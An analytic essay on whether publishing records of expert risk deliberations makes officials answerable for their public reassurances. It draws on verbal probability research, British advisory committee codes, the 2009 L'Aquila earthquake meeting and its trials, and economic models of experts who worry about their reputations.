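# Recording and publishing expert risk deliberations: does it make officials accountable for their reassurances?

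## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Before a minister says anything about a volcano, a vaccine or a reactor, a group of specialists has usually met in private and given its view. The minister, a press officer or sometimes the group's chair then speaks to the public, often saying that the danger is small and that the experts agree. The public cannot check whether the experts do agree, because they were not at the meeting.

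One remedy is to record such meetings and publish the recordings, the minutes and any dissenting views. Supporters hope that officials who know the record will be published will keep closer to the experts' conclusions, and that those who stray from them will have to answer for it. One can happen without the other, and a public that can read exactly how a minister misstated the advice may still have no way to hold the minister to account. A meeting in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, shortly before a deadly earthquake, made the problem famous. It now also arises with companies that assess the risks of their own AI systems.

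From here on, a *reassurance* is a public statement by someone in authority that a risk is absent, small or under control. Many reassurances are correct. *The gap* is the difference between what the experts concluded in private and what officials told the public. A *deliberation record* is any record of what experts said while assessing a risk, such as a recording or a summary.

### From five estimates to "no danger"

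In a hypothetical case, five engineers meet to consider whether a dam will fail in the coming month. Their honest estimates are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20 per cent, with a median of 2 and a mean of 6. After an hour of discussion, the chair writes that failure is "unlikely". That evening an official tells the people living below the dam that there is "no danger".

Three steps lead from the estimates to the official's statement. The engineers pool their judgements into a conclusion, someone writes it down, and the official announces it. Information can be lost at each step.

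Pooling estimates can do harm that is easy to miss. Suppose that evacuating the valley would cost a twentieth as much as the flood and would prevent the whole loss. On average, evacuation is then worth its cost if the probability of a flood is above 5 per cent. The mean estimate is above that threshold and the median is below it, so a committee that never discusses how to combine its estimates may not notice that the method determines whether evacuation seems justified. The engineer who estimated 20 per cent may have made a mistake or may be the only one who has inspected the spillway, and neither the mean nor the median shows which.

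Groups can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on the odds it expresses. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved American intelligence estimates, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 the board called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent's answer, 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20–80 to 80–20. The misunderstanding within the board troubled him more than the official's. A transcript of the board's meeting might well have shown the members agreeing on the phrase without revealing that they meant different odds.

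When a committee writes its conclusion in words, the same word can stand for different probabilities. For Kent, "unlikely" meant about one chance in four. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent and "remote chance" means anything up to about 5 per cent. By that scale, the dam committee chair's "unlikely" overstates all five engineers' estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything below 33 per cent, a range that includes all five estimates but is so wide that a reader learns almost nothing about them.

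Ordinary readers often interpret probability words differently from the official definitions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 volunteers sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of numbers the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 per cent, where the official range is 5–20, would score 10/19, or 53 per cent. The average score was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent when the official range appeared in brackets beside the word. Supplying the range in a pop-up or a linked table made no substantial difference to the score with words alone. In an earlier experiment they describe, readers opened the linked table only one time in eight. Of the four phrases tested, "unlikely" produced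 the least agreement. Interpretations may differ even more among residents below a dam than among these volunteers at a screen, because people also adjust their interpretation of such words to how bad the outcome would be.

Experts still have reasons to like verbal probabilities. Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that a verbal probability can convey doubt in a face-saving way. All five engineers can sign a statement that failure is "unlikely", and no single outcome will prove it wrong.

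The third loss occurs at the announcement, when the official drops the qualifier altogether. The official may have read the minutes and trimmed them, or may only have heard the chair say "nothing to worry about" in the corridor. Someone who later compares the published minutes with the broadcast will see that "unlikely" became "no danger". But unless the minutes are unusually full, that person will not see the two earlier losses, because the minutes will not show that "unlikely" described the estimates poorly or that one engineer's estimate was ten times the median.

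### Kinds of record

A *verbatim record* is an audio or video recording, or a word-for-word transcript. *Attributed minutes* are a written summary that identifies who held each view, while unattributed minutes omit the names. A *dissenting opinion* is a participant's recorded statement of disagreement with the group's conclusion. Committees can also record their votes, or each member's own probability estimate. In the dam case, these records would show rather different things.

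| Record | What a reader would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed minutes | The committee concluded "unlikely" | Who doubted, and usually the numbers |
| Attributed minutes | Which engineer worried most, and roughly why | Any figure or argument the drafter left out |
| Transcript | Every figure and reason that anyone spoke aloud | Tone, and whatever members kept to themselves |
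| Audio or video | The same, with the hesitations and interruptions | Unspoken doubts and talk outside the room |
| Individual estimates | 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20, and so both averages | The reasons behind each number |
| Vote on the wording | Perhaps 5–0 for "unlikely" | Nearly all of the disagreement |
| Dissenting opinion | The argument for 20 per cent | How far apart the other four are |

If a committee's five members each wrote down a risk estimate before anyone spoke, readers could learn more from those estimates about how the committee combined its members' judgments than from hours of recordings. The estimates would do little to show whether the discussion was any good. The committee could publish them, along with the dissenter's reasons, with very little effort.

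Two kinds of document from AI companies are similar to the items on this list but don't belong on it. A *system card* is a developer's report on its tests of a model, usually issued when the model is released. A *risk report* is a developer's argument for an overall judgement of the risk from its models. Both give outsiders a finished account, which shows who in the company disagreed only if the company chooses to include that.

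Whatever the format, someone has to decide who drafts the record, who may correct it, what to black out and when to release it. The British government sets out its defaults in the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which covers the outside experts who advise its departments. Under the code, minutes generally do not attribute comments to individuals. The committee's secretariat drafts them. It has a duty to be impartial and should be free of departmental interests, but it commonly comes from the organisation that the committee advises. It may also move sensitive material into an unpublished annex. Where members cannot agree, the record should set out the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each, and name the members who hold them only if they ask to be named.

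The order in which people see a draft matters too. Under one advisory council's *SAC handbook 2021*, the secretariat circulates the minutes for comment only after the chair has approved them, so a member who thinks "unlikely" was the wrong word has to challenge wording that the chair has already accepted. Committees also differ in whether their minutes name who said what. The chair of the FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, must ensure that the minutes record individual members' views "where appropriate", which gives the chair considerable discretion.

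*Publication lag* is the time between a meeting and the release of its record. Committees under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* generally approve minutes at their next meeting and publish them as soon as possible afterwards. Those that meet infrequently should publish them within three months. If a dam is at risk of bursting, minutes released on this schedule can help a later inquiry but come too late to help residents. Under a separate rule in the code, committees should normally make their advice public when they give it, and a chair can issue an interim statement shortly after a meeting. When a danger is fast-moving, prompt release of the advice matters far more than the date of the minutes.

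The usual defence of minutes with little detail is that they encourage frankness, which the code asks chairs to protect. People who know they are being watched may prepare better and argue more carefully (the *discipline effect*), or they may hide their doubts and side with the expected view (the *conformity effect*). Theory alone cannot establish which effect is larger.

Another rule in the code is that sponsoring organisations should not make announcements on subjects relating to a committee's advice without clearance from the chair and members. An official who followed it would have had to show "no danger" to all five engineers first. If the official ignores it, the engineer who estimated 20 per cent will find it hard to object publicly. Members should support the committee's position once it has one, and when they talk to journalists in a personal capacity they must not comment on its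 outputs or its confidential discussions. The chair, who wrote "unlikely", is the proper person for the engineer to complain to.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition suits the question better than the much broader use of the word, which often covers almost anything good in government.

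A press release does not count as accountability under this definition, because it gives nobody a chance to question the official. Neither does an account that the official was free to withhold. The official must face possible consequences, but these need not be legal or actually occur. Bovens counts the ordeal of explaining oneself before television cameras as a consequence, and he cites the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose reputation and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

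Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, so a minister who takes questions in parliament about misquoted advice has been accountable, whatever happens next. Bovens requires that the minister could face consequences, since otherwise the minister is only providing information. Bovens's stricter definition is better here, because the complaint about false reassurances is that officials can make them without facing consequences.

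Transparency is different from accountability. Bovens treats open government as a very important prerequisite for accountability, since forums need information, but publication does not oblige any particular forum to look. A transcript of the dam meeting could sit unread on a website for years. Fox, in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, adds that transparency works through shame, and some people are shameless. He would rather ask which kinds of transparency lead to which kinds of accountability, and under what conditions.

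Accuracy is also distinct from accountability. If the mean estimate is right, an official who says the dam poses "no danger" will appear vindicated 94 times in 100, while one who honestly says "about 6 per cent" will look foolish to some people whether or not the dam holds. The outcome is therefore a bad test of a single reassurance. It is fairer to compare the reassurance with what the official had reason to believe when speaking, which requires a record. Public trust is a poor measure too, because officials can keep it by successfully concealing a risk and may lose some of it by honestly admitting doubt.

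A forum must also decide who should answer, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four options: the forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. He thinks the individual approach is morally the most adequate, but it also depends most on records. Everyone knows who said "no danger" on the radio, but without a record of the briefing, a forum can't tell whether the official softened the chair's message or repeated it faithfully. Attributed minutes would help more with the experts, by showing which engineer said 20 per cent and which said 1. In a company that employs both the experts and the spokesman, and also profits from the product, there may be no forum to hold them to account.

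### What would count as improvement

A policy of recording and publishing would be worthwhile only if it did at least one of three things. It could lead officials to make fewer unsupported reassurances. It could lead them, or someone else, to correct such reassurances sooner, ideally while people could still act on the correction. Or it could ensure that any consequences fell on the official who turned "unlikely" into "no danger", or on the chair if the chair supplied the phrase, rather than on the engineer who dissented.

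The word "unsupported" matters because a count of all reassurances would mislead. If the five engineers had all put the risk at one in a million, "you can sleep safely" would have been good advice. Officials could also lower the count by saying nothing, or by saying things too vague to be false, and people in the valley would be no better informed.

A departure from expert advice belongs to the gap only when the official misdescribes the risk to make the decision look easier than it was. An official may accept the 6 per cent and still decide against evacuation, because moving hospital patients is dangerous or because the money would save more lives elsewhere. British rules allow for this. Under the *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, officials should publicly explain a decision that appears inconsistent with scientific advice. Under the *Principles of scientific advice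 to government*, a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first.

The same test applies to unsupported alarm. An official who chose the highest estimate and announced that "experts fear a one-in-five chance of collapse" would also be misreporting the meeting, and might prompt the evacuation of a valley. Even the chair's mild word, "unlikely", could cause alarm. A resident who looked it up on the British intelligence scale would find a probability more than ten times the engineers' median.

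## The L'Aquila earthquake meeting of 2009

L'Aquila is the capital of Abruzzo, a region of central Italy with a long history of destructive earthquakes. From October 2008 a swarm of small tremors shook the area, with more than a hundred in March 2009. Buildings began to crack and schools often closed as a precaution. Giampaolo Giuliani, a retired laboratory technician, was telling people that he could predict a large earthquake from radon gas readings, a method that mainstream seismologists don't accept. Many residents followed an old local custom of leaving their houses after a strong shock, and some were sleeping in their cars.

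On 31 March 2009 a group of scientists met in L'Aquila to discuss the tremors there, and that evening officials told the public not to worry. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Nobody had recorded the meeting. Most of what we know about it comes from the criminal trial that followed, especially the local court's judgment, Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), which reproduces the minutes, the television interviews and long passages of testimony.

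### The call, the meeting and the broadcast

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 shock struck, the strongest so far. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Department of Civil Protection, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, and told her in crude terms that her staff must never write such things. Investigators were listening to the line, and the call became public during the trial. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) translates it at length. Bertolaso went on to say that he would bring the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila to "shut up any imbecile". He said the meeting would be "more of a media move", held "because we want to reassure and calm people".

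He also told Stati that the scientists would say a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy, so the big one would never come. But small shocks release too little energy for that. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 release about as much as one of magnitude 5.3. It would take some 2,800 of them to match the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that came a week later.

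In its press release that day, the department gave a different purpose for the meeting, which was to give citizens all the information scientists had about the tremors. The department also said it saw no cause for alarm, as the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported. Bertolaso said in court he had convened the experts because months of alarms had left people in distress and panic.

He summoned the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department. Faxes went out at about half past seven in the evening for a meeting the next day. Claudio Eva, a geophysicist at Genoa, told the court that he had been surprised to be called to L'Aquila over a magnitude 4 earthquake, and that an official had explained that there were "some disputes" in the area. The commission's rules required ten members to be present, but only four came: Eva, the volcanologist Franco Barberi, who was its vice-president, Enzo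 Boschi, who ran the national geophysics institute, and the earthquake engineer Gian Michele Calvi. Boschi brought a colleague, Giulio Selvaggi, and the department sent Mauro Dolce, the head of its seismic risk office. Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer, opened the meeting. The mayor, Stati and about ten other officials were also present.

The meeting lasted an hour. The scientists agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that the tremors had done little damage so far and were unlikely to grow stronger. Barberi said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings. Imperiale and Vanclay point out that nobody asked the head of the regional civil protection office, who was present, what emergency plans he had.

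A few minutes before the meeting began, De Bernardinis had given an interview to a local station, TV Uno. Although the reporter said he wasn't asking for the miracle of being reassured, De Bernardinis told him there was "no danger". He said the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable, because energy was discharging continuously. When the reporter suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, De Bernardinis agreed and specified a Montepulciano. The station broadcast the interview after the meeting, so viewers took it for the meeting's outcome.

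De Bernardinis, Barberi, Stati and the mayor, Massimo Cialente, sat on the panel at a press conference immediately after the meeting. According to Imperiale and Vanclay, Barberi and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso later that evening and told him that the meeting "went as instructed".

Two moderate shocks hit the town on the night of 5 April, before the main earthquake at 3.32 the next morning. After the shocks, some families who would once have gone outside stayed in bed.

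### Two sets of minutes

Lorella Salvatori, a geologist in the department's emergencies office, took handwritten notes during the meeting. She typed them up on 1 April and emailed them to her managers on 2 April. She also gave De Bernardinis a paper copy and emailed one to Dolce, and neither told her of any mistake. The official minutes are a separate text. Dolce prepared them, and the commission's members signed them in L'Aquila on the afternoon of 6 April, after the earthquake.

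Published accounts disagree about whether the draft or the signed version is longer. Imperiale and Vanclay give the draft two pages and the signed version five. This looks like a mistake, because the prosecutor at the trial read from "page 3 of 5" of the draft, and Eva described the draft as the more extensive document. The order matters because the fuller draft already existed four days before the earthquake, while the shorter signed version came afterwards, from people who knew the earthquake had happened.

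The table sets De Bernardinis's interview beside both texts.

| De Bernardinis on television | Signed minutes (6 April) | Draft minutes (typed 1 April) |
|---|---|---|
| The swarm is "certainly normal" for this sort of territory | L'Aquila is in a seismic zone, so nobody can state that there will be no earthquakes (Eva) | The sequence "announces nothing", but sooner or later a big earthquake will come here (Barberi) |
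| "There is no danger" | Strong earthquakes return after very long periods; one like that of 1703 is improbable soon, though not absolutely excluded | The same, with return periods of 2,000 to 3,000 years (Boschi) |
| Scientists keep confirming a favourable situation, with a continuous discharge of energy | Nothing on this | Barberi asks his colleagues what they make of the claim |
| Some fairly intense shocks, but little damage | The shocks can hardly damage structures, though brittle elements may suffer | These shocks "certainly" should not have caused damage (Calvi) |
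| "We are ready to face the situation" | Buildings need reinforcing (Boschi) | Old houses may suffer damage to ceilings and other non-structural parts (Barberi) |

In this interview, De Bernardinis repeated his superior's message from the day before. He cannot have been misreporting the meeting, because the meeting had not yet started. He told the reporter that the scientists would assess the swarm later that day.

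The worst mismatch between De Bernardinis's reassurance and the scientists' views was over energy. The scientists held that a swarm is no use as a warning and that a large earthquake was improbable, but these views don't imply that the tremors were a good sign. De Bernardinis could call the situation "favourable" only by also assuming that each small shock made a large one less likely by releasing energy. Eva and Selvaggi both told the court that this was wrong.

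On other points he was closer to the experts than his critics acknowledge. In a surviving audio fragment from the press conference, he says "we do not expect an increase in magnitude". Pietrucci and Ceccarelli (2019), in *Scientist Citizens*, list this among his errors because no expert had put it so flatly. But in the draft minutes, Barberi calls it "very improbable" that the magnitude will grow within a swarm, and Boschi "would exclude" that the swarm was the preliminary to anything. His statement removed some of the experts' doubt, but not much. The mayor told a television reporter that there should be absolutely no risk to structures, and the court traced the mayor's words to Calvi.

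### What a recording would have settled

Barberi's question about energy received more attention at the trial than any other passage, and it appears only in the draft. Salvatori recorded Barberi as saying that he had heard the head of the department, "even if he's not a geophysicist", tell the press that frequent tremors discharge energy and make a strong shock less likely. Barberi asked his colleagues what they could say about that. Eva spoke next, and said that nobody could rule out earthquakes and that he worried more about the ones that come without such precursors.

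Witnesses remembered this exchange differently. Salvatori was sure that Barberi had used those words and that nobody mentioned energy again. Stati remembered almost everyone saying that small shocks discharged energy. Selvaggi was just as sure that the subject never came up, because he would have jumped out of his chair if it had. Barberi had no precise memory, but thought that if he had asked the question, he had done so a little ironically. An audio recording would have settled what was said and in what tone.

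Salvatori insisted that she had taken down the exact words, and the judge accepted her notes as a faithful reproduction. But they weren't complete, as Selvaggi pointed out: they leave out a remark of his about swarms that he thought important and that appears in the signed minutes. The omission of the energy question doesn't prove that Dolce was hiding something either, because a two-page summary of an hour's talk leaves out most of it.

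A recording might also have clarified whether somebody's remark that the shocks could damage only cornices and other loose parts was a description of the tremors so far or a forecast. Defence counsel suggested it was a description. Gianluca Braga, a prefecture official who attended the meeting, had understood it as a scenario for a future event. If the experts were describing past tremors and the officials took the remark as a forecast, a true statement had already become a false reassurance during the meeting.

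One person at the meeting disagreed, but neither set of minutes recorded it. Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist who worked for the neighbouring region of Molise, had arrived late and listened. He thought it was a mistake to call the swarm normal and a worse one to treat magnitude 4 as its upper limit. He told his manager by telephone that the same reasoning would have put the limit at 2.8 a week earlier, before the magnitude 4 earthquake, and asked what would happen if the next week brought a 5. His manager confirmed the call to investigators in 2010. Both men gave their accounts after the disaster, when it was easy to remember having had doubts, but the argument is good regardless of when he made it. Del Pinto was not a member, so nobody asked for his view, and he did not volunteer it.

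Boschi, one of the participants, also changed his mind about how good the minutes were. A document of the Camera dei Deputati, the lower house of the Italian parliament, quotes him describing the text that Dolce showed him on 6 April as confused, imprecise and incomplete. Boschi complained that De Bernardinis had cut the meeting off at half past seven with nothing agreed. But when the prosecutor asked him in court whether a reader of the minutes would get an accurate idea of what had happened, he said that they would get a fairly good one.

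His complaint that nothing was agreed is central to the case. Calvi testified that the commission's minutes usually ended with recommendations to the department. If this meeting ended without any, the experts left officials no agreed text to depart from. Salvatori partly disputed the complaint, because she recalled everyone accepting Barberi's summary that swarms are not precursors. Still, nobody at the meeting had decided what the public should be told.

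A complete recording of the hour-long meeting would have missed the most damaging evidence, as would a rule requiring committees to publish their minutes. Bertolaso planned the reassurance in a telephone call the day before, and two of the experts reported back to him by telephone on the night of the meeting. The first call is known word for word only because investigators happened to be listening.

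### Three rulings

Prosecutors accused the six scientists and De Bernardinis of assessing the risk badly and then giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, leading people to stay inside who would otherwise have gone out. The defendants were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, as newspapers abroad often reported. The indictment named 37 of the dead and five of the injured.

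On 22 October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He treated them as jointly responsible for what the town had heard, attributing De Bernardinis's words on TV Uno to the whole commission because he considered the minutes and the interviews to have the same content. He found the best indication of the meeting's reassuring effect in the last sentence of the draft, where Stati thanks the experts for statements that will let her reassure the public. For each victim, he also considered whether the reassurance had kept that person indoors, and he found no such link for eight of the dead.

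The appeal court acquitted the six scientists on 10 November 2014. According to Imperiale and Vanclay's summary of its reasoning, the meeting was not a proper meeting of the commission, because the department had called it under emergency procedures and too few members had attended. The scientists were advising the department in private, and nobody had proved that they knew of the press release or of any plan for a public statement. The court also found that their analysis of the swarm was scientifically correct and that only the department was responsible for informing the public. The judges upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years.

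The Supreme Court of Cassation confirmed this outcome on 20 November 2015, partly on other grounds. It considered the status of the meeting irrelevant because the scientists owed the department competent advice either way. But they only had to use the best available knowledge, and they had done so. The law required diligence but did not prescribe a method of assessing risk, so the court could not hold them personally liable for omitting, for instance, the poor state of the town's buildings, which everyone at the meeting had known about for years.

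Billi had found no real difference between the experts' discussion and the public message, and he convicted the experts along with the official. The appeal judges found that the two differed and convicted only the official. Both courts had ample written evidence in the same minutes, draft and interviews, but they disagreed on the central question of whether the public message matched the experts' discussion.

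By Bovens's definition, De Bernardinis was accountable, because he had to explain himself to a forum that could punish him, and it did. The process took more than six years. It is harder to say whether the right people faced consequences. Bertolaso, who had composed the message, was not one of the seven. Prosecutors investigated him separately, and a court acquitted him in 2016.

### Whether the scientists should have spoken up

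Pietrucci and Ceccarelli, who study rhetoric, accept the acquittals as a matter of law but not as a guide to how scientists should act. They argue that the scientists had a civic duty to correct what officials said in their name, because nobody else could. They identify three occasions when the scientists did not do so. When Barberi raised the energy claim, nobody plainly called it false. When Stati announced that she would now reassure the public, nobody objected. At the press conference, Barberi kept quiet beside De Bernardinis, as did Dolce and Calvi, who were watching from the back of the room.

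De Bernardinis gave this argument some support in court. He said that nobody had told him anything different and that he trusted the experts completely. Bertolaso testified that he had repeated the energy theory to specialists hundreds of times and that none had corrected him. Both men had an interest in spreading the blame. But if Salvatori's notes are right, Barberi knew before the press conference that Bertolaso was telling journalists something no geophysicist should accept.

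The scientists replied that they had given advice in a closed meeting and that informing the public was someone else's job. Boschi argued in a letter to *Science* that the civil protection authorities were responsible for communicating risk and that he had spread no false information himself. He, Eva and Selvaggi said they had not known about the press conference. Eva added that he would have contested what was said there.

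After the earthquake, the Italian authorities asked an international commission chaired by Thomas Jordan, an American seismologist, to review earthquake forecasting. Jordan concluded from the L'Aquila case that advisers and decision-makers should, as a matter of principle, have separate roles. He also warned that scientists facing prosecution were learning to keep quiet. Pietrucci and Ceccarelli reply that the L'Aquila scientists got into trouble because they kept quiet.

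Their argument is much stronger against some of the six experts than against others. Barberi, Dolce and Calvi were in the room while De Bernardinis spoke. The other three had gone home and could have learned of the message only from the news, although national papers and broadcasters carried it in the six days before the earthquake. Interrupting a deputy head of civil protection in front of the cameras is also a lot to ask of an expert, especially one who, like Dolce, works for him.

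Jordan's separation also has a weak point. It relies on the official to understand the advice before passing it on, and De Bernardinis spoke before he had heard any. A simpler remedy would have been the British rule that a committee's chair and members clear announcements on the subject of their advice. Under that rule, six specialists would have had to approve the word "favourable" in writing, and at least two of them would have refused.

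### If the minutes had come out in time

If the department had put Salvatori's notes on its website on 2 April, when she emailed them to her managers, the people of L'Aquila would have had three and a half days to read them before the earthquake.

They would have found several sentences that contradict "no danger". Boschi could not exclude a repeat of the 1703 earthquake, Eva would not say that there would be no earthquakes, and Barberi expected a big one sooner or later. A local journalist could have compared these statements with the TV Uno interview and asked De Bernardinis which scientists had confirmed to him that the situation was favourable. He would have struggled to name one, and that might have been enough to get the energy theory withdrawn. The theory had done particular harm because it led people to take each new tremor as good news.

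But the same readers would also have read that a large shock was improbable, that large shocks recur every two or three thousand years, that swarms do not signal a larger earthquake, and that the tremors were unlikely to damage buildings. At the end, a councillor thanked the experts for helping her to calm people. Pietrucci and Ceccarelli maintain that nobody can read the signed minutes as reassuring, but Billi found them, together with the draft, reassuring enough to convict. A worried parent living in an old stone house might well have found them reassuring too.

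A more careful message went out that same evening, which provides some direct evidence of what such a message could do. After the meeting, Barberi, who had chaired it, told another local broadcaster that swarms only very rarely develop into something worse, but that this did not allow anyone to rule out a stronger shock. His statement was a fair summary of the discussion, but it did not displace "no danger". Residents who heard both messages that night seem mostly to have remembered the reassurance.

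Neither text would have helped people much in deciding whether to go outside after a shock on the night of 5 April. The scientists had spent much of their hour on whether anyone can predict earthquakes, with Giuliani in mind. The international commission, which first met in L'Aquila on 12 May 2009, also considered the more useful question of forecasting. Its report, published by Protezione Civile (2009), covers both deterministic predictions, which claim that an earthquake will happen at a given place and time, and probabilistic forecasts, which give the odds. On 31 March the experts rightly dismissed prediction but did not go on to make a forecast for the coming week. Because nobody at the meeting gave odds or advice, publishing the minutes could not have supplied them.

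Prompt publication would probably have embarrassed De Bernardinis, and it might have saved some lives by dispelling the idea that tremors were a good sign. But the published advice would still not have been a warning. The damage came partly from the experts' advice and partly from the gap between that advice and what the public was told, and publication can address only the gap.

### What the commission published afterwards

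Officials continued to withhold information for at least a few days after the earthquake. Boschi later told the newspaper *la Repubblica* that on 8 April his institute had written a report warning of further shocks as strong as the one that had just destroyed the town. He sent it to Barberi, who wanted an urgent joint meeting. By Boschi's account, which Blitz Quotidiano carried, the meeting never took place and the press release that Bertolaso had asked to see in advance never appeared. On television, Boschi described a recorded conversation with Bertolaso about whether to tell people of a possible new shock, and said "We decided not to".

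In May 2012 two strong earthquakes struck Emilia, in northern Italy, and killed more than twenty people. This time the commission, which had new members, warned of a further risk instead of reassuring the public. On 8 June the government released its assessment that if seismic activity resumed in the area, there was a significant probability that the stretch of fault between Finale Emilia and Ferrara would produce shocks comparable to the largest so far. The commission gave no figure for this probability. Many people around Ferrara overlooked the condition and expected to be hit next, but no such earthquake followed.

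The commission published another blunt assessment on 20 January 2017, two days after four earthquakes above magnitude 5 had shaken the mountains north of L'Aquila. It saw no sign that the sequence was ending and pointed to nearby faults that could produce earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7. Its chair, the physicist Sergio Bertolucci, then spoke on television about the dams at the Campotosto reservoir and mentioned Vajont, where a landslide into a reservoir killed about 2,000 people in 1963. The remark caused far more alarm than the written assessment, and the dams' operator replied that its inspections had found no damage. Again, no earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7 struck in the following months.

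Neither outcome proves the warnings wrong, and we cannot credit the change of tone to publication alone. When the commission issued its Emilia statement, seven men were still on trial for reassuring L'Aquila, so an adviser who had followed the hearings had good reason to warn rather than reassure. By January 2017 the scientists' acquittal was final and the commission was still publishing its doubts, which suggests that fear of prosecution does not fully explain the change. The commission's written statement in 2017 covered only what the faults could do. The panic over the dams began with one man's remarks to a television reporter, as the false reassurance had in 2009.

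## Models and laboratory experiments on committees that are watched

If someone had recorded the L'Aquila meeting for publication, the scientists might have prepared better and corrected the claim about energy on the spot, or they might have said less. Economists have built models of when to expect each response. In most of these models, an expert wants to look competent to people who cannot easily judge competence. A few economists have also tested the models' predictions in laboratory experiments with students.

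### Why a watched expert might keep quiet

An engineer on an expert committee might think a dam has a 20 per cent chance of failing when four colleagues put the chance between 1 and 5 per cent. The engineer cares about the valley but also wants a seat on the next committee. The people who make appointments can't check the estimate against the outcome, because the dam will probably hold even if the engineer is right. If the minutes give names, though, they can see that one engineer disagreed with four. Good engineers who look at the same dam should reach similar answers, so the appointers will suspect that the dissenter is the weakest of the five. An engineer who foresees this may say 5 per cent instead, or nothing, and the committee then acts without hearing an estimate that might have changed its decision.

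Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, make this reasoning precise with a committee of two. Each member is either competent or not, and doesn't know which. A competent member sees the truth, while an incompetent member's view is no better than a coin toss. If outsiders start by giving each member an even chance of being competent, they would expect both members to be competent in four of 16 such committees, and those four all agree. In eight, only one member is competent, and the two agree by luck in four. In the last four, neither is competent, and they agree in two. A given member is therefore competent in six of the ten committees that agree, or 60 per cent, but in only two of the six that disagree, or 33 per cent.

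Disagreement therefore damages both members' reputations, even if one of them was right, because outsiders can't tell which one. Once the committee has decided, both members gain by claiming that they agreed all along. Visser and Swank call this showing a united front. Under the British code for advisory committees, dissenters are named only if they ask to be, and in this model nobody would ask.

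In the same model, the committee is considering a project that looks bad at first sight, so it should approve only if both members independently like it. If outsiders see only the decision, they infer from an approval that the members agreed, and put the probability that each is competent at 60 per cent. After a rejection, which might conceal a disagreement, they put it at 45 per cent. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve a project on which their views conflict. With these numbers, they start to do so once the difference between looking certainly competent and certainly incompetent is worth about seven times the project's expected loss.

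If a warning is the unusual decision, a committee could gain standing by issuing one, so caring about its reputation doesn't always lead it to reassure the public. But Visser and Swank assume that outsiders never learn whether the decision was right, whereas after an earthquake warning the public usually sees weeks pass without an earthquake.

### Seeing the advice and seeing the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that outsiders benefit from seeing how things turned out, but can end up worse off if they also see what an expert advised.

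His numerical example can be restated with a volcano that is equally likely to erupt or stay quiet. Half of all experts are good, and nobody, including the experts, knows which. A good expert always recognises a coming eruption, but if the volcano is going to stay quiet, a good expert's reading is right only half the time. A bad expert's reading is right half the time in either case. Experts who simply report their readings will be right five times in eight.

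Now suppose that outsiders see each forecast and believe it to be honest. If the volcano erupts, they conclude that an expert who forecast quiet is bad, and that one who forecast an eruption is good with a probability of two in three. If it stays quiet, they learn nothing about skill from either forecast. Forecasting an eruption therefore never looks worse than forecasting quiet, and it looks better if the volcano erupts. An expert who cares only about reputation will forecast an eruption whatever the reading was, so forecasts carry no information and are right half the time.

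If outsiders learn only whether the expert was right, and not what the expert advised, the best way to look good is to be right. The expert therefore follows the reading and is again right five times in eight. Because eruptions are public, this kind of secrecy in practice means hiding which adviser said what.

This is the conformity effect, and its direction depends on what outsiders regard as skill. If good experts stood out by recognising harmless tremors, every expert would forecast quiet. That case seems closer to L'Aquila, where the commission met while a technician kept raising the alarm, and a geophysicist could appear competent by being unlike him.

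In Prat's model, publication does harm only when one answer makes an expert look much cleverer than the other. If a good expert can also recognise a quiet volcano at least three times in four, experts still forecast honestly when their advice is published. Outsiders then get advice that is just as good and learn more about who deserves to give it.

Prat also argues that the advice should not come out before people can see the result, because only the fear of being proved wrong stops an expert from giving the clever-sounding answer. He notes that the thirty or more countries with open-government codes all allow some secrecy while a decision is under way, and that Sweden withholds papers until the government has carried the decision out. This is difficult to apply to a dam, because residents need the advice before they know whether the dam will hold. One compromise would be to publish the five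 estimates that evening without names and add the names when the danger has passed. Colleagues might still guess who said 20 per cent, but most employers and journalists could not.

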